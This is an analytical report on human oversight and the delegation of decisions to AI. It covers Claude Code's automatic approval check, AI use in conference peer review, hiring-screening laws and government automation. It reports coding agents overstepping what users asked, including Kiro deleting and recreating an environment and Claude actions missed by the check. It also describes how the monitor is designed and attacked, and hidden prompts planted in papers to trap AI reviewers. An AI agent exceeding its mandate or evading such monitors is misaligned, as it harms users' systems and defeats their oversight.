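In this test, the automatic check and a human together would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the automatic check alone.

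Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. People who click through prompts quickly are also more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of the decline.

The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so some may have assumed that no command could do real damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made others more careful. The results come from the company that sells the automatic check and was about to make it the default. A developer protecting their employer's customer database might well do better than 13.6%, but would be unlikely to stay alert through hundreds of prompts a day.

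People did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

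They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. A developer may see hundreds of harmless technical prompts before a dangerous one appears. Approval prompts may therefore work reasonably well when there are few of them and people can understand them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automatic check. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

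### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automatic check works. Some actions skip it, including reading files and editing them inside the project. For most others, a second model reads the user's messages and the action the agent wants to take. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

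The check has two steps. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons about it at greater length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

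Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete a batch of them. The check should block this, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The automatic check's accuracy depends on what it has to catch. In March 2026 it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so careful human review does catch some such actions. Anthropic wrote that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

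In most of the misses examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The check has to infer what the user meant, so it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands in the tester experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can resist attacks, such as a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the task.

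An action must pass the automatic check before taking effect, and the check isn't affected by fatigue. But it also delegates more to AI, because an AI system now makes the approval decisions that the user still made before. Switching to the automatic check would add protection for the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, while a developer who reads every command before approving it would give up some control.

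*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that an AI reviewer was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users might have little or no control over it. Claude Code does let users add rules about what to block, and they can still choose manual approval.

### How the default changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an optional automatic check, and in July it made the option available to all users. On August 14 it made the check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

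In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans. By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started with the automatic check, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A few uses still started with manual approval, including a configuration for American health-privacy rules.

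Users wanted fewer approval prompts before Anthropic introduced the automatic check. They were already skipping prompts, and Anthropic says it wanted to give them a safer way to do so. Anthropic's marketing describes two employers that also wanted the change. The software company Gusto adopted the check because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely, while management at Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees.

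Vorwerck (2026), also writing for Anthropic, gives workload as the reason in *Running auto mode in production*. Once agents run for hours or several work in parallel, human review becomes the bottleneck. In a hypothetical example, a developer who runs four agents that each produce 60 prompts a day has 240 to answer. At 15 seconds each, that takes an hour, and 15 seconds isn't long enough to understand a complicated command.

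But a new default mostly affects people who never asked for the change, because anyone who wanted the automatic check could already turn it on. In the February data, new users kept some manual approval in about 80% of their sessions, and a new default is most likely to change their behavior. Delegation grew among these users because the seller changed a setting, which is vendor push.

Anthropic also encouraged the change by no longer charging users on the affected plans for the extra computation the check requires. Users who had chosen a different default might also get a one-time message asking if they wanted to switch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer, since people can then use its product for more work. It reported that Team and Enterprise users of the automatic check completed about 25% more pull requests.

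The growth began with users who were tired of prompts and started skipping them. Anthropic then built a safer way to skip them and made it the default for everyone else. The safety argument for this change is fairly strong if most people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker for the minority who do read them. The change also makes later usage data harder to interpret. Before August, people who worked without manual approval had usually chosen to, but now they may only have left the settings alone. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would be better evidence of what users want.

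The default also matters for regulation. In February, Anthropic advised against laws that would require a human to approve every action, arguing that they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The tester experiment supports this argument, though such laws would also be costly for a company that sells agents. The better results in Yan's experiment suggest that requiring approval for a few important actions might work.

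### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

An employer can let agents run freely and still require a person to approve the code before it reaches customers. Amazon reportedly strengthened this requirement after incidents involving AI, although the company disputes much of the reporting.

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report summarized by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said misconfigured access controls could cause such an incident with any developer tool, but it added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a confirmed case of an employer adding human review after an incident with an agent, though Amazon didn't present the review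 requirement as a rule about AI.

The Amazon rule reported in March 2026 is less certain. Amazon's shopping site had suffered several outages. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by Ars Technica, quoted an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

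Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. A day after its first article, Fortune (2026) noted that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the internal document, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

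Amazon apparently did tighten its review in some form. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day program covering about 335 of the systems that matter most to customers. In an internal document, Treadwell called the measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" to changes. Both accounts could be true if Amazon slowed all changes to these systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A sign-off rule specifically for AI-assisted work remains unconfirmed.

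A rule requiring a senior engineer's signature would face the same difficulty as the approval prompt, because it wouldn't give that engineer more time to read. According to NDTV, engineers using AI were producing more code, which had caused problems in the usual review process. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, June 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer thought human review broke down under repetition.

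Amazon kept encouraging its engineers to use AI but changed its message. In October it revised its guidelines for software engineers, and *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) stressed results over the choice of tools. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the guidance is that engineers should embrace AI but also recognize when it doesn't help. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as much AI as possible for its own sake.

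The memo tells engineers that if AI doesn't benefit their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". But it also recommends looking at the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools (Neely, 2026, *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*). An engineer who honestly reports that AI didn't help could end up in the group that managers are watching.

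## Peer review at machine learning conferences

Peer reviewers at machine learning conferences are researchers who judge other researchers' papers, usually without pay. Unlike Amazon's engineers, they don't have managers who track how much AI they use, and some conferences have forbidden them to use it at all. Many use it anyway, which makes peer review a good place to look for staff demand, with reviewers as the staff and conference organizers as the managers.

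### How a conference chooses papers

In computer science, a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as one in a journal. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest of these conferences. Several reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, score it from 1 to 6 and write a report. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reports and recommends a decision, and more senior organizers make the final decision. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies ICML 2026, which accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6% of submissions. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Several of the conference's organizers were on the research team.

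Each paper needs about four reviews, so ICML makes authors share the work. Authors must nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" from among themselves for each submission, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to run the process. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the conference's program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes this as giving back for the service that authors receive. ICML may reject papers by reviewers who fail in their duties.

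Submissions to ICML more than doubled in a year, from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML statistics*) to 24,661 in 2026 (ICML, 2026). AI is part of the reason. The program chairs complained that authors were submitting many small variations on one theme, and said generative AI had made this worse. Reviewers may therefore be using AI to cope with work that authors' use of AI helped create.

Each reviewer's workload need not grow in proportion to submissions, because every new paper also brings in a potential reviewer. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while the program committee tripled to 28,000. The number of papers per member therefore fell by about a third. At ICML, main-track reviewers wrote about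 five reviews each.

Conferences may lack experienced reviewers as much as they lack reviewers overall. ICML says its pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. The growth has also affected area chairs. One describes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* getting 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and having to find time for them on weekends.

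### A choice of two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. That November the program chairs surveyed past reviewers to decide what to do next. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, reported that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed AI. About 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing. These figures are rough, since the survey on the ban got only 74 replies from 500 people, but the organizers concluded from them that a single rule would alienate many reviewers whether it banned AI or allowed it.

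So ICML adopted two policies for 2026:

- The conservative policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing. They could not ask it to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

Under the permissive policy, a reviewer could ask a chatbot to explain a mathematical concept in the paper, but could not ask it whether the paper should be accepted. The policy was meant to let reviewers delegate some of the work while still making the decision themselves.

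Authors could require reviewers to follow the ban on AI use, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers who gave a preference, 16.2% wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that no reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI was assigned to the ban.

That makes the later violations more striking, though not everyone under the ban had chosen it freely. Area chairs recruited 486 reviewers after reviewing had begun, and they had to follow the ban regardless of preference. ICML also required anyone whose paper could be reviewed only under the ban to be willing to follow it as a reviewer, so some people may have agreed for a co-author's sake.

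### 795 reviews and a much larger number

In March 2026 ICML announced that 506 reviewers had broken the ban in 795 reviews. The organizers had put a marker in the papers that human readers wouldn't normally see. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review, the marker would usually leave a trace. A person had checked every flagged review.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Of the reviewers caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. The rejections also punished their co-authors, who may have known nothing about the AI use. Area chairs also had to look for replacement reviewers.

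The organizers' figure of about 1% gives violations as a share of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy. Of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the share was 1.5%. This is a minimum, because the marker could miss anyone who reworded the chatbot's answer. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that it might catch only some of the "most egregious and careless" use. The method had also been public for almost the whole review period.

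Kim and colleagues later surveyed reviewers anonymously, leaving out those ICML had caught. Of 732 who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. If that rate held for all reviewers under the ban who weren't caught, about 2,400 of them broke it, nearly five times as many as ICML found. However, the respondents were volunteers, and reviewers who had won awards for good work were overrepresented among them.

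The study used three measures of what happened under each policy:

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews with a trace of the hidden marker** | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| **Surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking their policy** | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| **Reviews a detector classed as human-written (reviewers assigned at random)** | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The last row is the best evidence of the ban's effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who would accept either one, so the 13-point gap probably comes from the policy and not from the kind of person who chose it. The ban reduced AI use, but about half of the reviews written under it still didn't look fully human. Some of those may be false alarms, or reviews edited with grammar checkers that the ban allowed.

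The survey also suggests that the ban kept some reviewers from using AI. Of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used it, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Some of them would presumably use AI if the rules allowed it, so actual use understates the demand.

### From polishing to judging

Of the reviewers who used AI, 73.8% used it to polish their writing and 66.5% to understand the paper, the two most common uses. But some reviewers under the permissive policy went further than it allowed, with 24.2% using AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths and weaknesses. The policy didn't clearly cover checking technical correctness, which 40.7% used AI to do.

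One reviewer said that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". That is close to delegating the decision, even if the reviewer wrote every word of the report. Some respondents warned that any permitted use would grow in practice. The survey can't test this because respondents took it only once, so it doesn't show whether those who began by using LLMs for polishing later used them for judging.

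Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline AI use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about which uses were appropriate. Of all reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said it saved them time. Workload is therefore a plausible cause, although people who have broken a rule may also prefer to blame something other than themselves.

Another possibility is that AI is good at reviewing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (October 2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons that they cite had mixed results. In one, on 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At ICML, 76.2% of the reviewers who used AI thought it had improved their reviews, so some may have used it because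 they expected a better review as well as a faster one.

The choice of policy made almost no difference to whether papers were accepted. Kim and colleagues randomly selected a tenth of the papers that allowed AI in review and moved them to the policy that banned it. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively.

The study doesn't show that AI use has no effect on scores, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Among randomly assigned reviewers, the policy changed whether the reviewer used AI in only about 13 reviews in 100. If using AI raised a score by half a point, the average score would rise by only about 0.06, which is too small for the study to rule out.

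Such an effect is possible. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, found that reviews at another conference gave higher scores the more AI-generated text they contained, and concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be the most likely to use AI. Emi's company, Pangram, also sells the detector.

### Penalties at ICLR and traps at NeurIPS

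Emi studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026. Pangram classed 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated and more than half as having some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for whatever they posted.

After complaints about poor AI-written reviews, ICLR said it would use detectors only to flag suspicious cases and would have area chairs identify the bad reviews. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The rule applies whether or not AI wrote the review, so ICLR doesn't have to prove how a reviewer worked. However, it relies on area chairs, who are also short of time, to check the reviews.

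The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) went back to hidden markers in 2026. It let reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload papers to them, because that would breach confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported a social media backlash against the markers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on".

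Auer ran into a more practical problem when he found the hidden text in a paper. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text to manipulate AI reviewers, as some authors have done. He withdrew the objection only after finding the same thing in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, said the method wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review and that people put too much of the blame on reviewers.

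Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that hidden prompts were "viable and feasible" and that researchers had given them "overwhelming support". He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. Shah led the ICML scheme, so he isn't a neutral judge of its popularity, and even wide support wouldn't resolve Auer's complaint that honest reviewers feel like suspects. But authors also need to trust the process, and those who asked ICML for a review without AI had reason to be angry if they didn't get one.

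### Whether detection reduced AI use

Nobody appears to have published figures on whether the penalties reduced AI use in later rounds. ICML's next round hasn't started. Its submission deadline is January 22, according to Huang, Mairal and colleagues in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. NeurIPS 2026 reviewed papers after ICML announced the penalties, but under a different rule. Its organizers told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective.

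Even if fewer reviewers are caught, they may be using AI just as much and hiding it better, since they now know about the markers. In the ICML survey, several respondents praised the marker but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Repeating the anonymous survey, or the random assignment with a detector, would be more informative than counting the reviewers caught.

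### Demand without a sales campaign

The ICML case is some of the clearest evidence of staff demand so far. The organizers had banned AI outright in 2025, and they loosened the rule partly because reviewers wanted them to. Many of the reviewers still under the ban used AI anyway, even though it put their own papers at risk. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots, as do office workers who use unapproved tools. ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named, followed by Claude and Gemini.

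There is no sign of a sales campaign aimed at ICML's reviewers, apart from the general marketing of chatbots to the public. In a joint experiment with the organizers, Google offered authors a tool that gave feedback on their papers before the deadline, but it wasn't meant for reviewers.

Some of the demand came from reviewers under pressure from above. Reciprocal reviewers had to review or risk losing their own papers, and they made up 79% of those caught breaking the ban. It is unclear whether they broke it more often than others, because their share of all reviewers under the ban is not known. Machine learning researchers are also unusually familiar with AI, so other professions may behave differently.

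Some organizers are now using AI themselves. In 2026, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review, but people still made the decisions. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 53.9% of respondents supported some form of similar pilot at ICML and 29.9% opposed it.

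## Screening job applicants

Employers have a problem much like that of ICML's organizers. AI makes job applications easier to write, so employers receive more of them, and they can use software to avoid reading most of them. A recruiter can use the software to decide which applications to read first, or let it reject the others unread. An employer that lets software reject applications has delegated a decision, even if a person still chooses who gets the job.

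### How applicants and employers push each other

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one vacancy each (the numbers are invented). If everyone sends 10 applications, each employer receives 100, and a recruiter with ten hours can spend six minutes on each. If everyone then starts using a chatbot to write applications and sends 50, each employer receives 500, and the recruiter has only 72 seconds for each. There are still 1,000 people and 100 jobs, so the average person's chance of getting one is still 10%.

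No applicant can escape this by sending fewer applications than everyone else. An average application now has a 1 in 500 chance of success, so a person who still sends only ten has about a 2% chance of getting a job. Applicants face the same kind of trap as the two insurers that both dropped human review.

Employers may respond by having software score the applications and reading only the top 50. Applicants then work out or guess what the software rewards and ask a chatbot to rewrite their CVs to match. Once most CVs score well, the score is less useful, so employers raise the cut-off or add an automated test, which applicants also use AI to prepare for.

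In this loop, employers delegate screening to software because of their workload, even if the software gets no better at picking good employees. It could even get worse, because applicants are adapting to it.

Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* that there was no reliable source for the share of employers using automated tools to assess applicants, although surveys suggested that AI in recruitment was widespread and growing rapidly. They also knew of no seller whose tools fully replaced human discretion in hiring. But a tool can reject people without running the whole hiring process. If a recruiter opens only the 50 top-ranked applications out of 500, the software has in effect rejected the other 450, though the employer may still describe it as a sorting aid.

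### Employers, sellers and rivals

Most employers that use these tools lease them from software companies, according to Wright and colleagues. The sellers also offer help with summarizing CVs and scheduling interviews, so an employer that wanted only a scheduling tool might get a ranking feature in the same package. To tell whether managers or vendors drove the use of ranking, one would need to know whether the employer asked for it, who switched it on and who chose the cut-off score. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that the demand came from employers, who often went further than the developers intended.

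Competition between employers and the volume of applications are separate explanations for AI screening. An employer with no rivals would still be overwhelmed if every applicant sent five times as many applications. Competition would matter if, for example, an employer that took three weeks to read applications kept losing good candidates to one that screened them overnight.

Competition and rising application numbers are difficult to separate as reasons for adopting screening software because, when applicants start using chatbots, all employers in an industry get more applications at about the same time. Many of them may buy software that year without paying attention to each other. Better evidence of competition would come from employers that adopted screening software after their rivals did, even though their own applications had not increased.

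### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must post the results on their website and notify applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the share of its applicants that the tool selects by the highest share selected from any group. If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign.

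Local Law 144 has no such minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 may post the result and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. An employer can therefore obey the law fully and delegate as much as it did before. In theory, publicity would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones or stop using them.

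### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find this information. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University looked up 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

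The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

Some employers may have complied without the students noticing. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent to applicants later. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, the replies revealed two audits that the search had missed. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs. But students who had been trained for the task often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 or more pages, and an ordinary applicant would probably give up sooner.

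### Employers decide whether the law applies

Some of these employers may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools didn't count, so it doesn't follow that about 95% broke the law.

Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that weights the score at 40%, and experience and education at 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer leasing the same software could weight the score at 33%, experience at 34% and education at 33%, and not need one. Applicants can't see these weights, and the weights may not match how recruiters decide, since a busy recruiter may look at little besides the score.

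Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance."

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a year of a single violation, while a published audit showing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits may therefore leave out the employers with the worst results. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, would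 fall below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

One company's account suggests that the law changed what employers delegate. The company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply. This also suggests that it could recruit in the city without the tools, whatever its rivals were doing. But the company was describing its own conduct, and some of the silent employers may have used their tools without an audit.

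### The city's checks on employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. This is weak enforcement because applicants often can't tell that software has assessed them.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

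The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since become generally more aggressive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement could make it riskier to post a poor audit or none at all, but employers would still be the first to judge whether they need one.

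### Suing the seller

Local Law 144 imposes its duties on employers, although the software company usually trains and maintains the tool. In Mobley v. Workday, an American lawsuit, the plaintiff sued the software company instead.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes widely used human resources software. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026, a judge ruled that Workday must face California claims in the case (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether Workday discriminated.

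If Mobley is right about how his applications were handled, many employers let software reject applicants. It would still be unclear who wanted this, since each employer might have chosen strict settings or kept the defaults.

A victory for Mobley could still change what employers delegate, because it would give the seller a reason to limit what its software does for all its customers. A city that regulates employers one at a time can't easily bring about such a broad change. For now, the case has given sellers and employers reason to worry but hasn't required them to change how they screen applicants.

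### Colorado and California from January

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The narrower replacement applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's rules. Colorado's law covers a tool that helps make or guide an important decision, such as hiring, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules apply only when the tool substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by having a reviewer who understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

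The differences are easier to see with one ranking tool used in four ways. This table applies each definition to it, leaving aside exemptions such as California's for smaller businesses:

| How the employer uses the ranking | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low-ranked applicants unread | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A recruiter glances at the ranking and follows it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
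| A recruiter studies each file but gives the ranking the most weight | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A recruiter studies each file and weighs the ranking equally with other factors | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if it affects the outcome |

In California, whether the rules apply depends on whether the reviewer studies the applicant's file or only glances at the ranking. An employer could become subject to them simply because its reviewers gradually come to trust the ranking and stop studying the files. Colorado's definition is harder to escape by adding a reviewer. It is also closer to what Wright and colleagues recommended, which was to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.

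Colorado employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a tool. When they reject someone, they must explain what part the tool played and let the person ask how to correct wrong personal data. They must also provide meaningful human review, which could directly limit how much they delegate to the tool.

Employers may not feel the law's full effect in January. Colorado was still holding hearings on draft rules in late October, and the attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, staged deadlines. So far the state has mostly postponed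 its requirements, and any employer that has already cut back did so before it had to.

### The European Union's new deadline

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 26 requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That could rule out a recruiter overseeing the system if they approve its ranking of applicants without being able to question it.

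Employers were due to face these duties from August 2, 2026. In June the European Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The change came into force in late July, and the duties for hiring systems now start on December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The EU AI Act has banned AI that recognizes emotions in the workplace since February 2025, but the ban does not cover CV-sorting. The EU court's reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores might also apply to a hiring score that employers almost always follow.

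In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, yet dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and says the delay only gives the EU more time. It also gives employers sixteen months in which they can let software reject more applicants without meeting the Act's oversight duties.

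## Visa and benefit decisions in government agencies

Government agencies let computers decide cases long before employers began screening applicants with AI. The early systems followed fixed rules, so they show what can lead organizations to delegate decisions even to simple technology.

### Student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two areas of Dutch government went from officials judging each case to computers deciding nearly all of them. It describes three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system,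 answer questions and deal with objections.

Student grants went through these stages over about thirty years. Originally, officials knew many of the applicants and judged each one's circumstances, not always fairly. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. In the mid-1960s the department began using computers for tasks such as storing records and printing decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decisions, and officials were still formally responsible but mostly pressed a button to accept them. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided, so a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

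Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the license plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. Drivers can appeal to a prosecutor, but few do.

The change happened partly because the government widened the student grant scheme, which brought in more applications. Automation also led to more automation. A computer can print standard letters only if officials sort their decisions into standard categories. Once the categories exist, the agency knows which facts it needs and can ask for them on a standard form, which leaves officials with little to judge.

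Bovens and Zouridis think an agency with a large caseload changes in this way only if legal experts and system designers push for it and managers who want efficiency back them, so the demand comes from management. They mention no pressure from sellers, and staff at the grants agency were unhappy with what had become conveyor-belt work. Politicians approved the new rules and the spending on computers but never explicitly debated whether computers should make the decisions.

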